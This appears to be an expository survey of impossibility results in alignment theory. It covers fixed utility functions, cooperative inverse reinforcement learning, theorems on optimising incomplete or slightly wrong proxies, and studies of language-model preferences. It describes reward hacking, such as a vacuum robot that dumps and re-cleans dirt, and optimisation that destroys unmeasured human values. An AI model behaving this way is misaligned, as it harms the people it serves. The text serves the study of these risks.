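# Impossibility results for alignment with fixed utility functions and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

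## Fixed utility functions, CIRL and what an impossibility theorem says

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as people want them to. In the mathematical part of this work, researchers define an idealised agent and try to prove what it will or will not do. An impossibility theorem for alignment is a proof that no agent of a certain kind can meet a given set of requirements, such as serving a person well in every situation or accepting shutdown whenever someone asks for it.

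Two idealised agents matter most here. The first maximises a fixed utility function, an unchanging rule for scoring outcomes. The second is the robot in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a model from 2016. The robot starts out unsure what a person wants and learns it from what the person does. Whether the CIRL robot avoids the fixed-utility agent's problems depends on details of both models.

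### Utility functions and expected utility

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. Not all preferences can be represented this way. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the two standard conditions. Completeness means that for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that an agent that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. So far only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2, 3 represents the same preferences as 1, 2, 300.

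When outcomes are uncertain, the distances between utilities affect which action is best. An expected utility maximiser picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. For example, a delivery robot can take a fast road or a slow path. On the fast road, it has an 80% chance of arriving on time (utility 10) and a 20% chance of breaking the parcel (utility −20). On the slow path, it is certain to arrive late with the parcel intact (utility 5). The fast road has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4, so the robot takes the slow path.

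If we double all three utilities and add 3, the path still wins, by 13 to 11. This illustrates a classical result of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) restates, that two utility functions representing the same preferences over risky options can differ only by a positive rescaling and a shift. Changing a single distance between utilities, however, can change the choice. If the designer had scored the broken parcel at −10, the order of the three outcomes would be the same, but the fast road would be worth 6 and the robot would take it.

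A *fixed* utility function is one that the agent maximises throughout and that no later instruction or evidence changes. The agent's behaviour can still change when its probabilities do. If road repairs cut the risk of breakage to 10%, the expected utility of the fast road rises from 4 to 7 (with the original −20 for breakage) and the robot switches to it. An owner who shouts "take the path!" affects the robot's choice only to the extent that the shout changes its probabilities or the function scores obedience itself. If the designer meant −20 and typed −10, the robot maximises a proxy, a utility function that stands in for what people value and may differ from it.

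### From watching people to playing a game with them

Specifying a reward function by hand is hard even for small tasks. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again. The obvious alternative is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which an algorithm observes someone's behaviour, assumes that it is optimal or nearly so, and infers which reward function it would be optimal for.

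Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two faults in using IRL for alignment. First, a robot that simply adopted the reward function it inferred would want coffee for itself, when it was meant to fetch coffee for someone else. This is easy to fix. Second, IRL assumes that the person behaves optimally, but a person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is usually not teaching anyone how to make it. She would teach better by slowing down, explaining, and showing where the spare beans are.

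CIRL repairs both faults by turning the situation into a game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function at the start. The table gives the formal parts, with the office-supplies example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| S | the world states | paperclips owned, staples owned, round number |
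| Aᴴ | the human's actions | make 2 staples, 1 of each, or 2 paperclips |
| Aᴿ | the robot's actions | make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips |
| T | transition probabilities: the next state, given the current state and both actions | add the new items and go to the next round |
| Θ and R | the possible reward parameters θ, and a reward function that depends on θ | θ between 0 and 1; reward = θ × paperclips + (1 − θ) × staples |
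| P₀ | the prior: the starting probabilities over states and θ | every θ equally likely |
| γ | the discount factor, from 0 to 1, which shrinks later rewards | 1, so both rounds count in full |

Both players know the prior over θ. Chance draws θ from this prior, and the human observes θ. In each round, both players observe the state, act, receive the shared reward and observe each other's actions. The robot's posterior is its probability distribution over θ after observing the human.

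CIRL belongs to a wider family called assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (2025) traces that family to CIRL and to an earlier model by Fern and colleagues, the hidden-goal decision process, which treats the human as part of the robot's environment. CIRL makes the human a player, who has a reason to teach the robot because she shares in its results.

In the example, the human acts in one round and the robot in the next. Suppose her θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. IRL assumes an expert demonstration, in which she takes the action with the highest immediate reward. She therefore makes two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. A robot running IRL can infer from this only that θ is below one half. Its posterior mean is 0.25, which is all it needs to choose an action because the reward is linear in θ. It makes 90 staples, worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9 to her, which brings the total to 46.92.

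If she makes one of each instead, she earns 1 in the first round, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5, and it makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. She loses 0.02 in the first round but gains 4.1 in the second. Making one of each is better than making two of the same item for every θ between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.446 to 0.554. At the upper end, demonstrating two paperclips leads to 92 paperclips in total, which are worth more than 51 only if θ is above 51/92. An expert demonstration can therefore be suboptimal when the robot expects one.

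What the robot can infer from an action also depends on what the human would have done with a different θ. Two staples from an expert demonstrator imply a mean θ of 1/4. If the robot knew instead that she splits the range of θ into thirds and makes one of each in the middle third, the same two staples would imply 1/6. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a distinctive feature of assistance games is that the robot's belief update depends on the human's whole policy as well as the action it observed.

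### Why CIRL reduces to a one-agent problem

The standard model of one agent acting over time is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent cannot observe the full state, so it keeps a probability distribution over the states it might be in (its belief) and updates it by Bayes' rule as it receives signals. For example, a doctor treating an infection based on test results faces this kind of problem.

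CIRL has two agents, and problems in which several agents each hold private information are generally much harder than POMDPs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoided this difficulty with a technique from control theory. It adds a hypothetical coordinator that does not know θ and instructs both players before the human learns it. The coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a decision rule that specifies an action for every possible θ. The human applies the rule to her actual θ. The coordinator then observes her action, updates its belief about θ and issues the next pair of instructions.

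This coordinator is a single agent, and only θ is hidden from it, so it faces a POMDP whose states are pairs of a world state and a θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that for any pair of policies in the game, some coordinator policy earns the same discounted reward. It follows that at least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current world state and the robot's belief. The proof relies on θ being the only private information. In the partially observable assistance games of *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), the robot can also have private observations, so this reduction to a single-agent POMDP no longer applies.

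The reduction moves some of the difficulty into the coordinator's list of actions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the number of decision rules as the number of human actions raised to the power of the number of possible values of θ. With the three human actions in the office example, three possible values of θ would give 3³ = 27 rules, and ten would give 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

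A more basic limit is that the coordinator chooses both policies together. People do not get their policies from a coordinator, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the idea of programming both actors this way clearly infeasible. A theorem about optimal policy pairs in CIRL therefore applies to a human and a robot that agreed on their policies beforehand, and it need not hold when they have had no chance to do so.

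### What stays fixed in a CIRL robot

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state explicitly that the robot in CIRL always has "the fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human", while its belief about which reward that is changes. People sometimes describe CIRL as the alternative to giving a machine a fixed objective, which is right in the sense that nobody writes θ into the robot.

In the office example, the robot's prior mean for θ is one half. With no demonstration, it makes 50 of each item, which is worth 50, rather than 90 of a single item, which would be worth only 45 in expectation. After an expert demonstration of two staples, the mean drops to 0.25, so the robot makes 90 staples, which are now worth 67.5 in expectation. The demonstration changes the robot's beliefs about θ but not its utility function, which still assigns the same number to each combination of θ and production run.

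Formally, a CIRL robot is an expected utility maximiser whose outcomes include the unknown θ. It differs from a robot with θ fixed at 0.5, which makes 50 of each whatever anyone does. The CIRL robot treats human actions, including objections, as evidence about θ. The off-switch game, a later model of when a robot lets itself be turned off, relies on this. The difference fades as the CIRL robot learns, and once its belief has settled on one value of θ, it behaves exactly like a robot that had that value from the start.

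A theorem about fixed utility functions may or may not apply to CIRL, depending on whether its "outcomes" can include the human's unknown preferences.

### Reading an impossibility theorem

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, define an impossibility theorem as a demonstration that a problem cannot be solved *as described in the claim*. They sort the theorems relevant to AI by mechanism (deduction, indistinguishability, induction, trade-offs and intractability) and find that some are too specific or rest on implicit assumptions that limit where they apply.

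The office example gives a small impossibility theorem. *No robot that acts without observing the human can both give every possible person at least 49 and give 90 to the person who cares only about paperclips.* This is because only the 90-paperclip plan gives that person 90, and any chance of choosing another plan brings her average below 90. But the 90-paperclip plan gives nothing to someone who cares only about staples.

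The theorem covers robots that act without observing anything. Such a robot can easily meet either requirement alone, by making 50 of each item for the first or 90 paperclips for the second, but not both. This impossibility depends on the robot observing nothing. If the human first demonstrates using the teaching policy above, the robot meets both requirements, because the worst-served person then receives about 49.9 from the robot's round.

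The order of the quantifiers ("for every", "there exists") also matters, and it is easy to mix up in ordinary prose. For every blind plan, there is a person it serves badly. The much stronger claim that there is a person whom every plan serves badly is false here, because each θ has a plan that suits it.

Much of the confusion about negative results comes from conflating three claims: that a bad case exists, that every case is bad, and that bad cases are likely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a claim of the first kind, that in some games expert demonstration is not the human's best response to a robot that expects it. Not every case is bad in the office game, since the expert demonstration is also the best one when θ = 0.9.

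Unlike the other two claims, a claim that failure is "likely" requires a probability distribution over cases. If every θ is equally likely, the expert demonstration falls short for about 11% of people, and switching to the teaching policy raises the average total only from 69 to about 69.3. If the same robot instead meets a population whose θ all lie between 0.45 and 0.55, the expert demonstration falls short for nearly everyone. Correcting the robot's prior to match that population removes the problem, because the robot then makes 50 of each whichever demonstration it observes. The existence theorem is true in all three cases, even though the frequency of failure ranges from zero to nearly 100%.

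Experiments can give evidence of how common an effect is when a proof does not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot learning to navigate a grid, with 500 randomly drawn reward parameters. On average, demonstrations designed to teach beat expert demonstrations on every measure they used. This is evidence that the effect is common in such grids when rewards are drawn that way, but it does not automatically carry over to other settings, such as kitchens.

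If an agent is not *guaranteed* to behave well, at least one bad case exists, and one is enough to invalidate a safety certificate meant to cover the whole class. Whether this should worry the owner of a particular system depends on how often that system will encounter such a case and how bad the result would be.

### Do language models have fixed utility functions?

Theorems about fixed utility functions apply to agents that have one, and large language models fit that description only loosely. If a theorem does not cover these models, that does not show they are safe.

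The strongest evidence that a utility function can closely fit a model's choices comes from Mazeika and colleagues. They had 23 models make forced choices between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, then fitted a utility function with some random noise to each model's answers. The fit improved with scale. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle (x over y, y over z, z over x), and those models named their highest-utility option in more than 60% of free-form answers. As models got larger, the value they placed on a gamble also came closer to the average utility of its possible results.

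Later studies have mostly found structure in these choices but cast doubt on whether it amounts to a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models repeated questions and found cycles in their answers that a single ranking plus independent noise could not explain, even when the wording and the order of the options were held constant. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better. On moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from one for Gemma 4 31B to nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B. Cycles also appeared on factual questions, such as which city is larger, so not all of this inconsistency is about values.

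Averaging a model's answers can hide inconsistency in its choices. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models, with reasoning turned off, which of two moral violations was worse. In 36 of 60 sets of choices, the model followed a single ranking at least half the time on each pair; in 8, it did so at least nine times in ten. Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Yet when the researchers averaged all the answers, four of the five models appeared to share nearly the same hierarchy. Mazeika and colleagues also pooled answers across both orders, so some of the coherence they measured may come from the pooling.

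Another check is to improve an option and see whether a model chooses it more often. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from worst to best, and compared them all with the same 30 alternatives. They then plotted how often a model chose each version. On average, 59.5% of these curves rose without a dip, ranging from 10.1% for a base model without assistant training to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. The test is strict because one small dip fails a whole curve, and most curves did trend upwards. Reasoning improved consistency at all three sizes of GPT-5.4, but larger models were not reliably more consistent.

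The assumption that utilities are fixed holds up worst when the surrounding task changes. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) embedded the same choices in a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video script, and also presented them without any surrounding task. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model traded one for the other varied by a factor of 2.47. This variation matters because, as the delivery robot example showed, choices under risk depend on how much more one outcome is valued than another.

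Measured utilities may predict a model's choices without affecting how well it works. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices across seven models. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. The outcome was one that the model ranked either high or low. Language models acting as blind judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work that the models did after being told to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons.

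## Utility functions that leave out something people value

If a designer writes by hand the fixed utility function that an agent maximises, she will probably leave something out, because people care about more things than anyone can list or measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when such an omission does lasting damage. Its answer depends on whether the things people value compete for the same resources, and on how bad the world becomes when one of them runs very low.

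### Attributes that compete for resources

In the model, L numbers describe the state of the world. Each number is an attribute the human values, and her utility U goes up whenever one attribute goes up and the others stay the same. She gives the robot a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, with J < L, and goes up with each of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the remaining attributes *unmentioned*.

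The omission can do harm only because a resource constraint prevents the robot from raising the mentioned attributes without taking from the others. The constraint is a function C that rises with each attribute, and only states with C ≤ 0 are feasible. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

The robot starts in a feasible state and moves the world gradually through other feasible states. Beyond that, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume only that its proxy score eventually gets arbitrarily close to the highest feasible score (or grows forever, if there is no highest). Their results therefore apply to any optimisation method strong enough to do this.

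Their first theorem is that if the robot's route settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lower bound in that state. If one were still above its bound, the robot could lower it slightly, which reduces the cost, and use that reduction to raise an attribute the proxy counts. The resulting state would be feasible and have a higher proxy score, so the original state could not have been final.

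Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because well-being is very hard to measure. In the simulation, utility rises, levels off and then falls. It ends below its starting level no matter which two attributes the proxy contains.

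The best state has all four attributes at 5, for a total of 20. If no attribute can go below zero, the robot ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of about 14.1. If the system started at 2, 2, 6 and 6, its total has fallen from 16 to about 14.1, which is a real loss but not a catastrophe.

### An example with two attributes

The loss can be much larger when low values of an attribute reduce utility more. One example has two attributes, a and b, with a + b at most 10 and U = −exp(−a) − exp(−b). Each term is a penalty that shrinks towards zero as its attribute grows and becomes very large when the attribute is far below zero. The human's best state is a = b = 5. The proxy counts only a, so the robot moves as much as it can from b to a. The last column of the table gives results for a different utility function, U = a + b.

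| State | a | b | U = −exp(−a) − exp(−b) | U = a + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the human | 5 | 5 | −0.013 | 10 |
| Robot's end state if b can fall to 0 | 10 | 0 | −1.0 | 10 |
| Robot's end state if b can fall to −5 | 15 | −5 | −148 | 10 |
| Robot's end state if b can fall to −10 | 20 | −10 | −22,026 | 10 |

With the exponential utility function, the robot's behaviour can look good for a while. Suppose it starts at a = 1 and b = 5, where utility is −0.37 and 4 units of the resource are unused. If the robot uses the unused units first, a rises to 5 and the human reaches her best possible state. The robot then starts taking from b, since the proxy gives it no reason to stop. She is still better off than at the start until b falls to about 1.

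### The main theorem

The main theorem, which is about how far utility can fall, relies on a condition called compactness. The condition is that for every utility level u, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have utility of at least u is closed and bounded. This set ignores the lower bounds. It is always closed because U and C are continuous, so the condition only adds that it is bounded, meaning that no attribute can be arbitrarily high or low among these states.

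Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that compactness holds if and only if the following is true. *For every utility level u, every continuous, strictly increasing proxy, and every attribute k that it omits, there is a number B such that if the lower bound of k is below B, optimising the proxy brings utility down to u or lower.* If the proxy score converges to its highest value, utility ends up at or below u and stays there. If the score repeatedly approaches that value without converging, utility is only guaranteed to keep returning to u or lower.

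The exponential example shows how the forward half of the proof works. Let u be −100. A state with utility of at least −100 must have b no lower than about −4.6, because exp(4.6) is about 100. Since a and b share 10 units, the proxy score a can be at most about 14.6 in such a state. If b can fall to −4.7, the robot can reach a = 14.7, which is higher than in any of those states. A robot that keeps improving its score must eventually pass 14.6, and every state beyond that point has utility below −100.

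The general proof has the same steps. Compactness ensures that some state has the highest proxy score among the good ones. The robot can beat that score by taking a little from an unmentioned attribute and adding to a mentioned one, provided the lower bound is low enough. Without compactness, the good states might have no highest proxy score, so the robot could keep raising its score without leaving them.

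To prove the other half, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that compactness fails at some level u and construct a proxy for which the guarantee fails. Without compactness, there is a sequence of feasible states, all with utility of at least u, in which one attribute goes to plus or minus infinity. If it goes to plus infinity, they let the proxy count only that attribute. The robot can then visit these states one after another, so its proxy score grows without bound while utility keeps returning to u or higher. If the attribute goes to minus infinity, they build a suitable proxy from all the other attributes.

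This half of the theorem shows only that when compactness fails, the guarantee does not hold for at least one incomplete proxy. Other incomplete proxies may still be disastrous.

### Why the loss disappears when U = a + b

With U = a + b, the robot does exactly what it did before, and the human loses nothing because each unit taken from b is added to a, which she values equally. Compactness fails here because the states with a + b between u and 10 form a strip that extends infinitely in both directions.

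Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use *sensitivity* to describe the difference between the two cases. The sensitivity of an attribute is the utility the human gains, per unit of resource, when a little more of the resource goes into that attribute. With U = a + b, both sensitivities are always 1. With the exponential function, they are exp(−a) and exp(−b), both about 0.007 at the best state. When the robot reaches a = 15 and b = −5, the sensitivity of a is about 0.0000003 and the sensitivity of b is about 148.

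This kind of diminishing return is enough for compactness under three conditions, all of which the exponential example meets. First, each attribute's sensitivity must never rise as the attribute grows, and must tend to zero. Second, U and C must each be a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute. Third, C must rise by at least some fixed minimum per unit increase in any attribute.

A small change to the linear function shows that a failure of compactness does not, in general, make an incomplete proxy safe. Let U = a + 2b. If the proxy counts only b and a can fall to −5, the robot ends at b = 15 with utility 25, up from 15 at a = b = 5. Under the same utility function and constraint, if the proxy counts only a and b can fall to −5, utility drops to 5, and with a lower bound of −100 it drops to −90. Omitting the less valuable attribute is harmless here, but omitting the more valuable one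 can cause an arbitrarily large loss of utility as the lower bound falls.

### What the theorem rules out

The theorem shows that nobody can guarantee utility will stay above a given floor while a robot optimises a fixed, incomplete proxy indefinitely, regardless of how low the unmentioned attributes can go. This result requires that compactness holds, that the robot can shift resources between the attributes, and that it pushes the proxy all the way to its limit.

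In their introduction, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make the stronger claim that optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually leaves the human "arbitrarily worse off". This is an overstatement for any particular world, because each attribute has a fixed lower bound there, and utility cannot fall below its value when every attribute is at its bound. The theorem is weaker, since the number B depends on the proxy and on the level of utility in question.

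Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects to compactness partly because a lower bound on an attribute can stop a robot before it does any net damage. This is one of his two main objections. In his example, utility is x + y, the proxy counts only x, and the constraints are 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and x, y ≥ 0. The robot ends at about x = 4.25 and y = 0. Utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if the robot started at x = y = 3, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started at x = y = 2, even though compactness holds and the proxy is incomplete.

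His other objection is that compactness excludes too many utility functions. The condition fails for every utility function that has a worst possible value, and many reasonable ones do. For example, replacing the exponential U with exp(U) ranks all states in the same order but keeps every value between 0 and 1. The best state then scores about 0.987, while the robot's end state scores 0.37 if b can fall to 0 and almost nothing if b can fall to −5. The main theorem no longer applies, even though the robot's actions and their effects on the world are the same.

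Neth proposes a condition, Actual Balance, that avoids both problems. It holds if some attribute that the utility function leaves out starts above its lower bound, and every feasible state with that attribute at its lower bound is worse than the starting state. By the first theorem, a robot that finishes optimising drives the attribute to its lower bound, so under this condition it makes the world worse. For example, suppose a university department maximises its publication count. If its papers are now reasonably significant, and no number of insignificant ones would be as good, then the department will end up worse than it started.

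Actual Balance depends only on how states are ranked, so replacing U with exp(U) does not affect it. However, the condition is close to the conclusion it supports. The first theorem establishes that optimisation drives the omitted attribute to its lower bound, and the condition adds that the resulting world is worse than the present one. Applying the result in practice would mostly mean finding out whether that is true.

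None of these results gives a timescale. They describe where a robot ends up, and a proxy may work well for years before then. Neth points out that any result about the short run would need stronger assumptions about how the robot gets there.

### Holding the unmentioned attributes steady

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two solutions for the case where compactness holds. They also assume that U and C are smooth, U is concave (diminishing returns) and C is convex (rising costs).

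One way to avoid this problem is to forbid the robot from changing anything the proxy omits. The human fixes the omitted attributes at their current values in her own utility function and gives the robot the resulting function as its proxy. In every state the robot can now reach, the proxy equals her utility, so any increase in the proxy increases her utility by the same amount.

In the exponential example, suppose the world starts at a = 2 and b = 7. With b frozen, the robot can only use the one spare unit to raise a to 3, which improves utility from −0.136 to −0.051. It cannot reach the best possible utility, −0.013, because that would also require moving two units from b to a.

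It is difficult to make the robot preserve attributes that nobody has told it about. If the designers could list them all, they could include them in the proxy. Earlier researchers on impact minimisation tried to avoid this problem by penalising changes to the world as a whole. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that preserving unlisted attributes will remain hard to do reliably.

### Changing the proxy along the way

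The other solution is to keep the human involved. At regular intervals, she looks at the state of the world and gives the robot a new proxy, keeps the old one, or switches the robot off.

This alone does not guarantee the human any gain, because a robot might add a minuscule amount of a while destroying a huge amount of b and still raise its proxy score. Against the worst such robot, the human's best strategy is to switch it off immediately and gain zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it changes the attributes no more than its proxy score requires. No feasible alternative scores at least as well while changing no attribute more and at least one attribute less. An efficient robot still reduces b, but only to increase a.

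If the robot is efficient, the human should include in the proxy the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, meaning those she would currently gain most from improving. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, near the current state, every change that improves this proxy then also improves her utility, because the robot moves resources from places where they are worth less to places where they are worth more. Further away, the order of the sensitivities may change, so she has to update the proxy before the robot gets that far.

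How often she must check depends on how fast the robot shifts units from b to a. Suppose it starts at a = 4 and b = 6 in the exponential example, b can fall to −5, and the robot shifts one unit per second. If she checks after one second, she finds the world at its best, with a = 5 and b = 5, and switches the robot off. If she checks after ten seconds, she finds a = 14 and b = −4, and a utility of about −55.

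The guarantee also does not hold when the highest sensitivities are tied. Suppose there is a third attribute c of the same kind, all three share 10 units, and the world is at a = b = 2 and c = 6. The human wants the robot to take from c. But if her proxy can include only one attribute, say a, the robot may take from b instead, which leaves her slightly worse off.

Combining the two remedies solves this. At each step, the human includes only the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the robot keeps all the others fixed. In the example, the robot first trades between a and c until both are at 4, then between b and one of the others, and so on, until all three approach 3⅓, the best possible state. The supplement to the paper, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), has a proof that this always converges to a best state for the human. Utility rises until all the sensitivities are equal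 and no resources are left over, and such a state is optimal when U is concave and C is convex.

Neth finds the combined remedy too demanding. Any attribute might be the most or least sensitive one at some point, so the human must be able to measure all of them. To know their sensitivities, she must also be able to measure her true utility. If she could do all that, she would hardly need a proxy. The objection is weaker against the simpler version with an efficient robot, because a human whose proxy contains a single attribute needs to know only which attribute currently matters most.

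He suggests a more modest approach, which he calls chill optimisation. The human gives the robot the best proxy she can think of, stops it when things get worse, and tries again with a better proxy. She only needs to know whether utility is going up or down, but the approach may never reach the best state and may lose some utility before she steps in. She could also miss damage because its effects are delayed, or blame the robot for something it didn't cause, such as a natural disaster.

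The human can update the proxy or stop the robot only if the robot allows it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell build this into their model, in which the robot stops when it receives the signal. They also assume that the human judges each state correctly, and they leave the limits of human rationality to future work.

### Proxies that leave nothing out

Neth also criticizes the model for considering only proxies that omit attributes, which he calls subset proxies. He thinks they are worth studying because some things are hard to measure, but a proxy can go wrong in other ways.

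A designer might measure one thing because she believes it is correlated with another. Suppose the human cares only about a, but the proxy counts only b because the two have usually risen together. The first theorem still applies, since its proof requires the proxy, but not the human's utility, to increase with b. If a and b compete for resources, a robot that finishes optimising b drives a to its lower bound. Optimising b this strongly breaks the correlation that held when nobody was doing so.

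A proxy might also include every attribute but weigh them wrongly. The theorems don't cover this case, because the robot can't reduce any attribute without affecting its score. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) calls this a tradeoff proxy and shows that it too can lead to very bad outcomes.

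## Utility functions that are almost right

Suppose the designer includes every attribute, and the robot's utility function agrees with hers almost everywhere. Cross and colleagues ask whether a test before deployment could rule out disaster. In their model, researchers train an agent, check that its utility function is similar enough to the human one, and let it optimise the world without correcting it further. They study three such tests and prove when a disastrous utility function can pass each one.

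### Optimisers and catastrophes

The human utility function f and the agent's function g each assign a number to every state of the world. Any g that passes a test Cross and colleagues call a *proxy condition* is a proxy for f.

An *optimiser* takes a target utility function, starting probabilities for the states and a level of optimising power k, and returns new probabilities. It has to meet four conditions:

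- At k = 0, the probabilities stay as they were.
- As k rises, the expected value of the target never falls.
- As k grows without limit, almost all the probability moves to states where the target is close to its highest value.
- The expected value of the target approaches that highest value too. (For bounded utility functions, this follows from the previous condition.)

One example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies each state's starting probability by exp(k × g) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Another optimiser jumps to a single best state as soon as k is above zero.

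A function g is *η-catastrophic* if optimising it keeps expected human utility at or below η in the limit of unlimited power. This definition is demanding because the condition must hold for every optimiser and for all starting probabilities that give each state a nonzero probability. If η is the lowest possible human utility, g is called *catastrophic*.

### One wrong state in a finite world

The simplest test applies to a world with finitely many states. Utilities range from 0 (the worst imaginable) to 1 (the best imaginable), though no state has to have either value. An agent passes if g differs from f on at most a fraction β of the states.

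Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. Each train can go straight (a) or turn (b). Turning slows a train down, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| State | Human utility | Agent's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight (aa) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns (ab) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns (ba) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
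| Both turn and crash (bb) | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The two functions disagree on one state in four, so this agent passes whenever β is at least 1/4. If a Boltzmann optimiser starts with all four states equally likely, the chance of a crash is 25% at k = 0, 70% at k = 10 and over 99% at k = 50.

Their first theorem covers any f that is not constant and rates no state as perfect (exactly 1). *A catastrophic proxy passes the test if and only if β is at least 1/N, where N is the number of states.* Changing the utility of the worst state to 1 produces such a proxy. If β is below 1/N, a proxy that differs from f on even one state fails. A junction with 20 switches has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 settings, and a proxy that is wrong about only one of them can be catastrophic.

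A second theorem covers human utility functions that rate some states as perfect. If f takes at least three different values and P states are perfect, β must be at least (P + 1)/N for a catastrophic proxy to pass. If g also gives 1 to a perfect state, that state is one of g's best, and some optimiser will reach it. A catastrophic g must therefore give every perfect state a lower value than f does, and also give a bad state a higher one.

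A utility function can fall outside the definition and still lead to crashes. Suppose the human rates aa as 1 and the agent's only error is still to rate a crash as 1. The agent then has two top-rated options, aa and the crash, and a Boltzmann optimiser that starts from equal probabilities ends up crashing the trains half the time. This g is not even partially catastrophic by the definition, because another optimiser would always choose aa.

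### A thin spike in a continuous world

In the second model, a state is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of atoms in a box. Both utility functions are continuous, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The test samples states from a probability density, and the agent passes if the probability that g and f differ by more than a tolerance α is less than β.

Cross and colleagues proved that for every human utility function f, and every α and β between 0 and 1, some catastrophic proxy passes the test. Making the test stricter therefore cannot exclude every catastrophic proxy, as long as the test still allows some error.

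Their construction is easiest to follow on a line. Let f(x) = x for x between 0 and 1, so that x = 0 is the worst state. Let α be 0.1 and β be 0.01, and let the test sample the line uniformly. We can turn f into a catastrophic proxy in three steps:

1. Raise all values below 0.05 to 0.05 and lower all values above 0.95 to 0.95. These changes are within the tolerance, and now no state scores 1.
2. At x = 0, add a spike that reaches 1 and is 0.003 wide.
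3. At some other point, say x = 0.5, add a downward spike that reaches 0 and extends 0.003 to each side. The only purpose of this one is to give g the full range from 0 to 1.

The spikes cover 0.009 of the line, so the function passes, but its only top-scoring state is the worst one for the human. If β were a thousand times smaller, we could make the spikes a thousand times thinner and the function would still pass.

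It takes a lot of optimisation to find a spike this thin. If a Boltzmann optimiser starts with all points equally likely, expected human utility rises from 0.5 to about 0.95 at k = 50. It is still about 0.90 at k = 100, but drops to about 0.13 at k = 200 and almost zero at k = 300. Someone who watched only the early stages would conclude that the agent was working well.

The proof needs a spread-out sampling distribution, because otherwise even a thin spike might have a substantial probability. If f has one worst state and the test checks only that state, no fully catastrophic proxy passes, but η-catastrophic proxies still pass for every η above 0.

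A test that covered every state would do much better. Suppose g is within ε of f everywhere, and let x be the agent's favourite state and y the human's. Then f(x) is at least g(x) − ε, g(x) is at least g(y), and g(y) is at least f(y) − ε, so x is at most 2ε worse than y for the human. Small errors everywhere would therefore be fairly harmless, and the danger in the theorem comes from large errors in states the test rarely samples. *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?* (Cross, 2026) accepts that conditions like this bound on the error filter out the worst proxies, but argues that guaranteeing them seems infeasible, since a change in one tiny region can break them.

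### All the right attributes with the wrong weights

The third test uses the attributes and tradeoff proxies from the previous section. An agent passes if its utility function is continuous and increases with every attribute the human cares about, so it can differ from the human's only in how it trades off the attributes.

The result depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. *If the feasible attribute levels are bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists if and only if the human values some state on the frontier at η or less.*

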